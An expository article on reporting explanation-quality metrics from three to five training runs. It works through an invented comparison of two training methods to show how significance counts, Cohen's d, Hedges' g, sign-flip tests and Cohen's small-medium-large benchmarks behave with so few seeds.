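# Reporting explanation-quality results from five or fewer training runs: counts of significant runs, Cohen's d and what small samples can show

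## Explanation scores, training seeds and the two samples behind every result

An explanation-quality metric is a number that scores an explanation of a machine-learning model's output. For example, if a model labels a film review positive, an explanation method marks the words that supposedly led to that label, and the metric scores the marked words as an explanation. Researchers use these scores to choose between explanation methods and to compare ways of training a model, since some training methods are meant to produce models that are easier to explain.

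When a model is trained, a random-number generator picks its initial weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) and the order of the training data. The training seed is the number that fixes those picks. The same recipe with another seed yields a different model and a somewhat different explanation score. A run is one model trained with one seed and then scored. Runs cost money, so researchers often stop at three to five. Some then report a significance count, such as "4 of 5 runs significant". Others report Cohen's d, which is a difference divided by a standard deviation. The meaning of either summary depends on whether the model varied or only the examples used to score it.

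### Explanations and how researchers score them

The most common explanations of a single output are relevance scores, one for each word of a text or each pixel of an image. Keeping only the highest-scoring words gives a rationale, a snippet that supposedly supports the output. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 362 papers that propose explanation metrics, also covers free-text explanations, explanations by example, simpler models that stand in for the original, and concepts found inside a network.

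Learned features belong to that last family. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that researchers train on the internal activity of the first, to break that activity into features a person can label. It has its own training seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, and changed only the seed. In one case with 131,000 features, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. The explanation can therefore change with the autoencoder's seed even when the language model stays the same.

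Most metrics measure faithfulness, plausibility or stability. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg gave the now-standard definitions of the first two. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing people find it.

Removal is the usual way to get at faithfulness. If the highlighted words mattered, deleting them should lower the model's confidence. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked rationales, turned this into two scores:

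comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence with the rationale removed

sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence on the rationale alone

High comprehensiveness is good, and so is low sufficiency. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) introduces its test of explanations with the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The model gives "positive" a confidence of 0.78, and the explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". On those two words alone the confidence is 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.78 − 0.72 = 0.06. *ICE* rescales sufficiency against the confidence on an empty input, 0.50, and gets (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79, so the two words keep 79% of the signal. If deleting the two words left a confidence of 0.58 (an invented figure), comprehensiveness would be 0.78 − 0.58 = 0.20. A researcher repeats the calculation on every test example and reports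 the average.

The natural baseline for such a score is what randomly chosen words get, which can be above zero. DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words in turn and averaged the drops in the model's confidence. On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the highlights from a popular method called LIME scored 0.437, compared with 0.081 for randomly chosen words.

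The online catalogue that DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, keeps alongside the review by Dembinsky and colleagues also includes metrics that disturb the input instead of removing parts of it, then correlate the change in the prediction with the relevance scores. All of these metrics are proxies, because nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, warns that their conclusions can differ between tasks and models. Results can also depend on how words are removed. Basu and Chakraborty tested whether words picked by attention (the weights a language model places on earlier words) did better than the same number of random words. For the Llama 3.2 model on e-SNLI, attention won 86.4% of the time when they deleted the other words, and 42.6% when they replaced those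 words with text from other examples.

Plausibility metrics compare the words an explanation selects with the words people marked, for instance by dividing the number of words in both sets by the number in at least one. A method can score well on plausibility but badly on faithfulness. On movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention agreed with the human markings better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1), while LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). Basu and Chakraborty found essentially no correlation between plausibility and faithfulness in three language models.

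Stability can mean, among other things, that similar inputs get similar explanations or that the same input gets the same explanation twice. For learned features, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that a similar feature reappears in an independently trained autoencoder. This last kind of score compares two runs, which makes it easy to overcount. Five runs give ten pairs, but each run appears in four of them, so the ten scores are far from independent.

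Dembinsky and colleagues point out that few of these metrics have an agreed threshold for a good score. That probably explains some of the appeal of p-values and Cohen's d, which appear to supply one.

### Test examples within a run, seeds across runs

If one trained model's explanations are scored on 1,000 film reviews, the average would be slightly different on another 1,000. This is sampling within a run, where the model is fixed and the test examples vary. Training again with a new seed produces a different model, which changes the average even on the same reviews. This is sampling across runs.

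The two kinds of sampling support different conclusions. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) distinguish a model (one setting of the weights) from a learning approach (the whole procedure that produces such settings). A significance test on a test set can check whether one model would probably beat another on further data of the same kind, but not whether the approach behind the first model is better. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction for BERT, a widely used language model from Google, which they pre-trained from scratch with 25 seeds. They write L(s) for the expected score of the model with seed s, and θ for the average of L(s) over all possible seeds.

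In that notation, "method B gives more faithful explanations than method A" is a claim about two values of θ. Because it covers models that nobody has trained yet, only more seeds can support it. A hospital that wants to know whether a highlighting tool works on the model it has already installed is asking about a single L(s), so it may need only test examples, not scores from other models.

The law of total variance, which *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) applies to repeated training runs, splits the variation in a score accordingly:

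Var(score) = E[Var(score | model)] + Var(E[score | model])

The first term is the variance that remains when the trained model is fixed, and the second is the variance between trained models. A bigger test set shrinks only the first. If the model's answers are partly random, the first term has two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness in the answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives formulas for separating them.

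Outside explanation research, several groups have compared the variation between training runs with the variation from sampling. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used a test set of 1,000 items, which implies a sampling error of about ±3.4 percentage points, and found that the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained an image generator with 25 seeds and scored each resulting model on ten fresh sets of images. The standard deviation of the quality score was 0.438 between models and 0.137 within one model. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports around fifty times as much variation from retraining a model as from resampling its answers. These ratios do not transfer to explanation scores, and the last two are based on repeated outputs, whereas an explanation study would usually sample test examples. Still,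 they make it unsafe to assume that variation between training runs is negligible.

"Seed" can also be ambiguous, because many language models are pre-trained on a huge body of text and then fine-tuned on a specific task, with a separate seed for each stage. A researcher who fine-tunes one public model five times varies only the fine-tuning seed. For one measure of gender bias, Sellam and colleagues saw scores between 0.1 and 0.7 depending on the pre-training seed, and five fine-tunings of a single public model would have missed most of that range.

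The sample size for a claim about a training method is the number of training runs. Five runs with 1,000 test examples each produce 5,000 scores, but n is 5. Setting n to 5,000 would be a mistake that biologists call pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* advises that n should count independent samples, and that several measurements on one subject do not increase it. Here each run is a subject, and its 1,000 scores are repeated measurements.

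### An invented data set

The figures below are made up. Two methods, A and B, train the same text classifier. For each of five seeds, a researcher trains one model with each method, using the same initial weights and data order, and scores both models on the same 1,000 test examples. The metric is comprehensiveness, so higher is better. Within each seed, the difference B − A has a standard error of 0.006.

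| Seed | Method A | Method B | B − A | Difference ÷ 0.006 | Per-run p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.412 | 0.443 | 0.031 | 5.2 | < 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.398 | 0.410 | 0.012 | 2.0 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 0.429 | 0.024 | 4.0 | < 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.421 | 0.417 | −0.004 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.409 | 0.426 | 0.017 | 2.8 | 0.005 |
| Mean | 0.409 | 0.425 | 0.016 | | |

The standard deviation (SD) describes how far individual values spread around their mean. For n values x₁ to xₙ with mean m,

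SD = √[ Σ(xᵢ − m)² / (n − 1) ]

Across the five seeds, the SD is 0.0085 for method A, 0.0125 for method B and 0.0133 for the differences. Each is a seed SD because it is calculated from the values of different runs.

The standard error (SE), SD / √n, describes how precisely the data estimate the mean. *Guidelines for selecting variability measure in limited-size ANOVA experiments* calls the SD descriptive and the SE inferential. For the five differences, the SE is 0.0133 / √5 = 0.0059. This is close to the 0.006 given above only by coincidence, because the 0.006 reflects 1,000 test examples scored with one pair of models, while the 0.0059 reflects five pairs of models. If a paper prints "± 0.006" without naming the sample, readers can't tell which kind of sample it reflects.

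A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many valid uses, captures the true value 95% of the time. With five differences, the interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean, compared with 1.96 for a large sample. Here it runs from −0.0005 to 0.0325. "Mean ± SE" bars give only a 58% confidence interval when n = 3, according to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, and the same calculation gives 63% when n = 5.

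*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines a p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the one observed if every assumption behind the test were correct, including the assumption of no difference. A small p-value may therefore mean that one of the other assumptions is wrong. A p-value is not the probability that the methods are equal. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, a cut-off they are supposed to fix in advance.

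A per-run test uses the test examples from one run as its sample. Explanation researchers have long used such tests. The DFKI catalogue lists fifteen papers under significance checks, which typically test whether an explanation beats a random or naive one, and a single trained model is enough for that. An across-seed test uses one number from each run. On the invented data, it divides 0.016 by 0.0059, which gives t = 2.69 and, with five differences, p = 0.054.

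Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, and their results show how much the choice of sample can matter. They used 25 seeds for each method and a bias score based on 60 occupations. To get a p-value, they resampled the data at random 1,000 times and measured how the difference between the methods varied. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. In that study, the small set of occupations was the larger source of uncertainty, which 25 more seeds would not have reduced.

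### Four summaries of the same numbers

In the last column of the table, four of the five per-run tests have p below 0.05, so a paper could report "4 of 5 runs significant". This count leaves out the size of each difference and the spread between seeds.

Cohen's d expresses the size of an effect in units of a standard deviation, but that standard deviation can be chosen in different ways. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, complains that quantities calculated in different ways are all called Cohen's d. In studies with several runs, at least three versions are possible.

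Paired d across seeds uses the SD of the seed-by-seed differences:

paired d = mean difference / SD of the differences over seeds = 0.016 / 0.0133 ≈ 1.2

The paired version of Cohen's d suits designs in which each model from method B is matched with one from method A, here by a shared seed. It also equals the paired t-statistic divided by √n, which again gives 2.69 / √5 ≈ 1.2.

Pooled d across seeds ignores the partnership and uses the spread within each group of runs. With n₁ and n₂ runs and standard deviations s₁ and s₂,

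pooled SD = √[ ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) ]

For the invented data, the pooled standard deviation is 0.0107, so pooled d = 0.016 / 0.0107 ≈ 1.5. Researchers need this version when the two methods have no seeds in common, for example because they use different architectures. With five runs, both versions of d calculated across seeds are very rough estimates.

For d across examples, the divisor is the SD of the differences over test examples. An SE of 0.006 from 1,000 examples implies an SD of 0.006 × √1,000 ≈ 0.19, and so

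d across examples = 0.016 / 0.19 ≈ 0.08

| Summary | Sample behind it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Significance count | 1,000 test examples, tested separately in each run | 4 of 5 |
| Paired d across seeds | 5 differences between partnered runs | 1.2 |
| Pooled d across seeds | 5 runs of each method | 1.5 |
| d across examples | 1,000 test examples | 0.08 |

The mean difference is 0.016 in all three versions of d. By Cohen's benchmarks of 0.2 for a small effect and 0.8 for a large one, the effect in this experiment is either large or below the benchmark for small, depending on the version of d.

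Basu and Chakraborty use another version of Cohen's d, and report a value of 2.50 for one explanation method on Llama 3.1 8B. They divide by the spread of scores over randomly chosen sets of words, with the model held fixed, so the 2.50 reflects no variation between training seeds.

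## What Cohen's d from five runs can and cannot tell

Cohen's d is useful because explanation metrics come in different units, and dividing each difference by a standard deviation puts them on one scale. Lakens adds that d lets researchers combine results across studies and plan the sample size of the next one.

Unlike a t-statistic, d doesn't grow with the number of runs. If the true difference between two methods is 0.3 seed SDs, five paired runs will typically give a t below 1 and 100 paired runs will give a t of about 3, but the true d is 0.3 in both cases.

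If the differences between paired runs follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, paired d can be converted into the percentage of seeds on which method B beats method A. A true paired d of 1.2 means that B beats A on 88% of seeds, and a true paired d of 0.2 means that it does so on 58%.

All of this holds for the true d, the mean difference divided by the SD when both are computed over every possible seed. Five runs give only an estimate of it. The paired d of 1.2 in the invented data could easily have come from a true d of 0.3 or 2.

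### How d and n determine p

For paired runs, the link between d and t follows from their definitions:

t = mean difference / (SD / √n) = (mean difference / SD) × √n = d√n

For two separate groups of n runs each, the same steps with the pooled SD give t = d√(n/2). The p-value of a t-test depends only on t and the degrees of freedom, which are n − 1 for paired runs and 2n − 2 for separate groups. A reader who knows n can therefore calculate p from d, or the size of d from p.

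With three paired runs, the formula is short enough for a pocket calculator:

p = 1 − √[ 3d² / (3d² + 2) ]

Bhardwaj, Vock and Steckhan (2026), in *Train, Test, Re-evaluate*, trained detectors to find hands in workshop photographs, using three seeds for each training recipe. They point out that a paired t-test on three seeds can miss even large effects, so they also report d, which they describe as "independent of n". But in a paired t-test t = d√n, so with n fixed at three, d and p carry the same information. Calculating p from d gives 0.012 for d = 5.29 and 0.001 for d = 15.91, matching their results. For d = 2.06 it gives 0.070, and they print 0.071, a difference that rounding explains.

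They advise readers to treat a result with p above 0.05 and d above 0.8 as a large effect that three seeds cannot separate from chance. With three paired runs, d = 0.8 corresponds to p = 0.30. Calling the effect "large" then relies on an estimate of d that is as uncertain as the test it was meant to compensate for.

Without n, d gives little information about the strength of the evidence. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) works through a pilot experiment with three paired seeds and differences of 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The paired d is 1.26, slightly higher than in the invented data, and p is 0.16. With five runs, the same d would give p = 0.048.

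Some rules that look like tests are thresholds on d. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) trains every model with three seeds and calls a difference significant only if it exceeds twice the pooled SD. This means d must be above 2, which corresponds to p below 0.07 with three runs per group.

Neither p nor d gives the size of the difference in the metric's own units. In the hand-detection study, one comparison has a difference of 0.087 on a detection score that runs from 0 to 1, with a d of 2.06. Another has a difference of only 0.017 on a stricter version of that score, but a d of 5.29, because the difference happened to vary very little over three seeds. The reliability of d therefore depends on how well three or five runs can measure an SD.

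### The standard deviation of five numbers

If the differences follow a normal distribution, the quantity (n − 1) × (sample SD)² / (true SD)² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. *Assessing standardized contrast effects in ANCOVA* uses this fact to correct standardized differences, and it also gives a confidence interval for the SD itself. With four degrees of freedom, 95% of the chi-square distribution lies between 0.484 and 11.14, so the limits for the true SD are

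lower limit = sample SD × √(4 / 11.14) = 0.60 × sample SD

upper limit = sample SD × √(4 / 0.484) = 2.87 × sample SD

In the invented data, the SD of the differences is 0.0133, so the interval for the true seed SD runs from 0.008 to 0.038. Even if the mean difference of 0.016 were correct, the true d could be from 0.4 to 2.0. With three runs, the interval for the true SD would run from 0.52 to 6.28 times the sample SD.

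A single seed can change d substantially. Without seed 4, the only one where method A did better, the mean difference rises from 0.016 to 0.021, the SD falls from 0.0133 to 0.0083, and d rises from 1.2 to 2.5. Leaving out any other seed gives a d between 0.97 and 1.12. A researcher who dropped seed 4 as a "failed run" would report the larger d and a lower p-value, 0.015.

Cohen's d also depends on the formula for the SD. By default, some software divides the sum of squared deviations by n rather than n − 1. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* points out that with three runs, the n − 1 SD is 1.22 times the other. With five runs the ratio is 1.12, so dividing by n is enough to raise a d of 1.20 to 1.35.

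### Why small samples inflate d

Cohen's d is too high on average because it divides by the sample SD, and underestimating the SD changes d more than overestimating it by the same amount. A sample SD that is half the true value doubles d, while one that is 1.5 times the true value lowers d by only a third.

Hedges (1981), in *Distribution Theory for Glass's Estimator of Effect Size and Related Estimators*, worked out by how much. The problem he had in mind was research synthesis in education and psychology, where reviewers were averaging standardized differences from many small studies. With m degrees of freedom behind the SD, the average d is the true d divided by

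c(m) = Γ(m/2) / [ √(m/2) × Γ((m − 1)/2) ] ≈ 1 − 3 / (4m − 1)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. For five paired runs m is 4 and c is 0.798, so d is about 25% too high on average. For three paired runs m is 2, c is 0.564, and d is 77% too high.

Multiplying d by c(m) removes the bias and gives Hedges' g. For the invented data:

paired g = 1.20 × 0.798 = 0.96

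pooled g = 1.49 × 0.903 = 1.35

The pooled version needs a smaller correction because two groups of five supply eight degrees of freedom.

The average estimate of Cohen's d depends on the number of runs, even though the true value does not. If one paper uses three seeds and another uses ten, their uncorrected values are not comparable, even when they study the same effect.

Averaging d over more datasets doesn't remove its upward bias. Hedges remarks that adding studies makes the uncorrected average estimate "the wrong quantity more precisely". If a researcher trained five pairs of models on each of 20 datasets, the average paired d would still be about 25% too high.

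The correction also does little about the spread. For paired runs, the variance formula that Hedges derived becomes

Var(d) = [m / (m − 2)] × (1/n + δ²) − δ² / c(m)²

where δ is the true d. If δ is 1 and n is 5, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.91, almost as large as the effect, and the correction only brings this down to 0.73. With three paired runs, m − 2 is zero and the variance is infinite. Extremely large values then turn up too often for the spread to settle down, so a d of 15.91 from three seeds is less remarkable than it looks.

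### An interval for the true d

An interval for d has to allow for uncertainty in both the mean and the SD. *Confidence Sets for Cohen's d effect size images* gives the distribution needed for a single set of differences. The quantity d√n follows a noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the t-statistic when the true effect is not zero. Its position depends on a noncentrality parameter, λ = δ√n, and it is skewed, with a long tail in the direction of the effect.

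The best modern treatment for small samples is probably Fitts (2021), in *Expected and empirical coverages of different methods*, which compares four ways of building the interval. The one that did best, the Steiger–Fouladi method, works like this on the invented data:

1. Convert d to t: 1.204 × √5 = 2.693, with 4 degrees of freedom.
2. Find the λ for which a t of 2.693 or more has a probability of 2.5%. A computer search gives λ = −0.046.
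3. Find the λ for which a t of 2.693 or less has a probability of 2.5%. This gives λ = 5.27.
4. Divide both by √5 to get back to the scale of d.

The 95% interval for the true paired d is −0.02 to 2.36. Method B could therefore win on anywhere from 49% to 99% of seeds. By Cohen's benchmarks, the effect could be anything from negligible to well above the threshold for a large effect.

If the researcher had stopped after the first three seeds, d would have been 2.32, with an interval from −0.05 to 4.7. For the hand detectors with d = 5.29, the interval runs from 0.64 to 10.3.

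Fitts found that the Steiger–Fouladi interval covered the true value very close to 95% of the time at every sample size he tried, down to five per group. Coverage fell as low as 86% for the Hedges–Olkin method, another "exact" noncentral-t interval, when he used it with an uncorrected d. It helps to name the method, since readers can't tell from the limits alone which one was used. The Steiger–Fouladi interval should start from d rather than g because it already accounts for the skew.

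Even a d of exactly zero would leave a wide range of effect sizes possible. With five paired runs the interval would be −0.88 to 0.88, and for pooled d with three runs per group it would be −1.6 to 1.6. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* states that three seeds can establish the absence of a large effect but not the absence of an effect. That is right if "large" means about 1.6 standard deviations, twice Cohen's benchmark for a large effect.

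A confidence interval for d is harder to calculate when runs share seeds but the researcher divides by the pooled SD. The interval then depends on the true correlation between paired runs, which can hardly be estimated from five pairs. *Bootstrap BCa confidence intervals for a standardized mean difference* (Fitts, 2025) finds that using the observed correlation instead causes errors, most noticeably below 50 pairs. In an earlier paper, Fitts calls the published methods for this design incorrect, including the one in *A review of effect sizes and their confidence intervals, Part I* (Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau, 2018). With five shared seeds, paired d is the version with a dependable interval.

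### What pairing does to d

Sharing a seed helps only if a seed that is lucky for one method tends to be lucky for the other. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, recommends pairing on the basis of this identity:

Var(B − A) = Var(B) + Var(A) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance measures how much the two scores rise and fall together. Only the seed noise that affects both models equally cancels out in the difference, though Bhardwaj and colleagues write that the noise from a shared seed cancels out. In the invented data, the correlation between paired runs is only 0.25. If it were 0.8, and each method's mean and spread stayed the same, the SD of the differences would fall to 0.0077 and paired d would rise from 1.2 to 2.1.

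Pooled d would stay at 1.5 throughout. According to Lakens, some statisticians prefer it because they want an effect size that does not depend on the design of the experiment. Others prefer paired d because they want the effect size to match the test.

### Five tests on the same five seeds

An across-seed test on the invented data can come out on either side of 0.05:

| Test | Result | Two-sided p | Lowest possible p with 5 runs per method | Lowest possible p with 3 |
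|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | t = 2.69, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.054 | no limit | no limit |
| Unpaired t-test | t = 2.36, 8 degrees of freedom | 0.046 | no limit | no limit |
| Welch's t-test | t = 2.36, 7.0 degrees of freedom | 0.0502 | no limit | no limit |
| Exact sign-flip test | 4 of 32 patterns | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Mann–Whitney rank test | 14 of 252 arrangements | 0.056 | 0.008 | 0.10 |

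The unpaired t-test gives a lower p than the paired one even though its t is smaller. Pairing removes some noise, but it also halves the degrees of freedom, which raises the threshold for t from 2.31 to 2.78. With a correlation of only 0.25, the noise reduction is too small to make up for the higher threshold. Welch's version of the unpaired test doesn't assume that both methods have the same spread, and that change alone moves p back above 0.05.

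This experiment used shared seeds, so the paired test fits the design. If a researcher ran all five tests and reported the unpaired one, the "significant" result would depend entirely on that choice. Even a test chosen in advance will sometimes mislead. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) reports p = 0.031 from five seeds each of two reinforcement-learning algorithms that perform equally well.

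The sign-flip test needs fewer assumptions than a t-test. If the methods do not differ and the differences are symmetric around zero, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so five differences have 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of signs. The test computes the mean for each pattern and counts how many means are at least as far from zero as the observed one. In the invented data, only the difference smallest in size, −0.004, is negative, so only the pattern with all five differences positive gives a higher mean. Those two patterns, and the same patterns with every sign reversed, make four, so the two-sided p-value is 4/32 = 0.125.

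With five pairs, the lowest possible two-sided p is 2/32 = 0.0625, because all five differences have the same sign in only two of the 32 possible sign patterns. The p-value would be the same if method B beat method A by 0.4 on every seed instead of 0.016. With three pairs, the lowest p is 2/8 = 0.25. A two-sided p below 0.05 requires at least six pairs, since 2/64 = 0.031.

This limit follows from what makes a p-value valid, so better programming cannot remove it. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, defines a p-value as valid if, when there is no effect, the probability that it falls at or below any threshold c is at most c. Without an effect, five symmetric differences all have the same sign 6.25% of the time, so a sign-based test that gave that pattern a p-value of 0.01 would be invalid.

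The t-test can give a lower p-value than the signs alone because it also assumes a normal distribution, which five values are far too few to check. In the hand-detection study, three seeds give p = 0.001, but the signs alone would give 0.25, so the lower value depends on assuming normality. That assumption may be reasonable for a metric averaged over 1,000 test examples, but averaging over examples does not make the variation between seeds normal. For instance, if training occasionally fails, the distribution over seeds may have two peaks.

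Du applied a sign-flip test to three paired seeds and allowed a claim of improvement only if p was below 0.05 and a bootstrap interval, computed by repeatedly resampling the observed values, was entirely above zero. On AG News, a dataset of news headlines, one change to the training recipe raised accuracy by 1.03 percentage points, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.20. The sign-flip test gave p = 0.24, while Welch's test gave p = 0.003. The sign-flip result is slightly below the smallest exact value possible with three pairs because Du drew sign patterns at random instead of listing all eight.

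With three pairs, practically no data could have passed the protocol, so the lack of any declared improvement is not evidence about the training recipes. Du presents this outcome as deliberate caution. Du also expects the protocol to detect moderate effects with five or more seeds, but with exactly five, the lowest possible exact p-value is still above 0.05.

Relying on the bootstrap interval instead of the sign-flip test would be worse. If all three differences are positive, every resampled mean is positive too, so the interval lies above zero. When there is no true difference, this happens one time in eight.

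With so few runs, the sign-flip test is coarse and is better used as a supplement. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports its sign-flip result of 0.25 alongside a t-interval for the mean difference, from −0.023 to 0.069. The interval includes zero, so the three seeds do not settle the direction of the difference. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses the test only to corroborate an effect-size threshold fixed in advance when few rearrangements exist. It draws 10,000 random patterns for its tests, so its p-values cannot fall below about 0.0001. Drawing more patterns would lower that limit, but not the separate limit that comes from having few runs.

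### Significant results exaggerate

With five paired runs, p falls below 0.05 only when |t| exceeds 2.78, so |d| must exceed 2.78 / √5 = 1.24. The invented result falls just short of this. If the true d is 0.2 (a difference of about 0.0027 in comprehensiveness when the true seed SD is 0.0133), any significant estimate must be at least 1.24 / 0.2 = 6.2 times the true value in magnitude. With three paired runs, the threshold is 2.48 and the factor is at least 12.

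Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, name two errors that follow from this. A Type S error is a significant estimate with the wrong sign, and a Type M error is a significant estimate with an exaggerated magnitude. They link both to power, the probability of getting p < 0.05 when an effect of a stated size exists. At the conventional target of 80% power, significant estimates are only 12% too large on average. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs become a problem when it falls below about 10%.

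Five runs often give low statistical power. If the true paired d is 0.2, power calculated from the noncentral t distribution is 6.4%, barely above the 5% of tests that would be significant if there were no effect. About one in six significant results at that d would favour the worse method. Reaching 80% power would require a true d of 1.7 with five paired runs, or 3.3 with three.

More runs make a real effect much easier to detect. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a rank test on five seeds missed a difference that was clear with fifteen (p < 0.002). A simulation in the paper estimated the power to detect a 1.5-fold difference at 0.33 with five seeds and 0.84 with fifteen. These estimates are also rough, because the simulation resampled the same five noisy seeds.

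Cohen's d can be exaggerated because the mean difference came out too large and because the SD came out too small. Converting the result back to the metric's own units leaves only the error in the mean. With a true d of 0.2 and normally distributed differences, significant results from five pairs would overstate the raw difference by a factor of about 4.4 on average, whereas they would overstate d by a factor of at least 6.2.

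Gelman and Carlin advise researchers to estimate a study's likely exaggeration by assuming a plausible true effect from outside information, because the study's own estimate may be exaggerated. Their main example is a study that found the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters (p = 0.015). Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that the true difference was well under 1 point. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from that design would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be about eight times too large on average.

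Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, is sceptical of the method and points out that Gelman has since said he values these calculations mainly as rhetoric, for study design and for interpreting reported results. The objection is partly justified, because the answer depends heavily on the effect size the researcher assumes. The threshold of 1.24 does not depend on that assumption. If a field publishes five-pair comparisons only when a paired t-test is significant, every published d will be above 1.24, whatever the true effects are.

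## What the threshold |d| ≥ 0.2 establishes

Some researchers report Cohen's d across seeds and treat |d| ≥ 0.2 as a meaningful difference. With five pairs of runs, a paired t-test requires a |d| of at least 1.24 for significance, about six times as much. Random variation between seeds alone pushes |d| above 0.2 most of the time.

### A planning aid from psychology

The values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 come from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, whose handbook on power analysis first appeared in 1969. He wanted his colleagues to choose their sample sizes deliberately. Cohen recalled in *A Power Primer* (1992) that the studies in one journal's 1960 volume had an average power of 0.48 to detect a medium effect.

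To calculate a sample size, a researcher has to assume how large the true effect is. That is hard with a new measure, so Cohen supplied conventional values of d for small (0.2), medium (0.5) and large (0.8) effects. A medium effect was one that a careful observer would probably notice with the naked eye. A small effect was noticeably smaller but not trivial, and a large one was as far above medium as small was below it. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15, these effects are differences of 3, 7.5 and 12 points.

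Cohen used these values to describe true effects in a population, not to test whether an observed effect was real. He gave 0.2 as a typical small effect, but later guides turned the values into lower limits. For example, Effect Size FAQ's *Cohen's effect sizes* (2022) defines a small effect as d ≥ 0.20.

In the handbook, Cohen called his definitions arbitrary, said they rested on his own intuition, and recommended them only to researchers with no better basis for estimating an effect. He also noted that a "small" correlation of 0.10 can correspond to a rise in survival from 45% to 55%, which most people would consider important.

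Defenders of the bands mostly argue that readers need some guide to size. According to Sportscience's *A New View of Statistics*, most people can't interpret an effect statistic but do understand "trivial", "small", "moderate" and "large". Effect Size FAQ recommends the bands as a fallback for results that have no meaningful frame of reference. Cohen also cited surveys that had found the medium value to be close to the average effect in various fields.

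Later evidence has weakened the empirical defence of Cohen's benchmarks. In *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found a median correlation of 0.16 in pre-registered psychology studies, where researchers fix their plans before collecting data. This is equivalent to a d of 0.32, well below Cohen's 0.5. They attribute the larger effects elsewhere in the literature to publication bias and questionable research practices. Effect sizes also differed so much between sub-disciplines that they consider a global benchmark impossible.

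Cohen's bands for d and for correlations are inconsistent. His medium correlation is 0.30, but his medium d of 0.5 is equivalent to a correlation of only 0.24. If we use these values as cut-offs, a correlation of 0.27 is small, while the equivalent d of 0.56 is medium.

GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, objects that choosing a standard effect size amounts to choosing a standard sample size without thinking about the experiment's purpose. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, call arbitrary standards uninformative and prefer to compare an effect with well-understood benchmarks or consider its concrete consequences.

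Explanation scores usually have a frame of reference, so the lack of one is a weak argument for using the 0.2 threshold. For instance, a gain of 0.016 on e-SNLI would be less than 5% of the gap DeYoung and colleagues found between LIME and random words, which is more informative than calling the gain "small".

### How often chance produces |d| ≥ 0.2

If two methods do not differ and the paired differences are normally distributed, t = d√n follows a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With five pairs, |d| reaches 0.2 whenever |t| reaches 0.2 × √5 = 0.447, which happens 68% of the time. The seed SD cancels out, so this rate is the same for every metric.

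| Observed \|d\| of at least | Five pairs | Three pairs | Two separate groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68% | 76% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 48% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 30% | 24% |
| 1.2 | 5.5% | 17% | 9% |

All the percentages in the table are false-alarm rates, because the true difference is zero in every case. A researcher who compares two identical methods on three paired seeds has a 30% chance of finding a "large" effect.

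Finding |d| ≥ 0.2 also does almost nothing to distinguish a small effect from none. If the true paired d is 0.2, about 71% of five-seed studies reach this threshold, compared with 68% when there is no effect. The 71% includes the 20% of all studies that reach it with the worse method appearing better. When estimates of any size are included, 33% of five-seed studies of this effect get the sign wrong.

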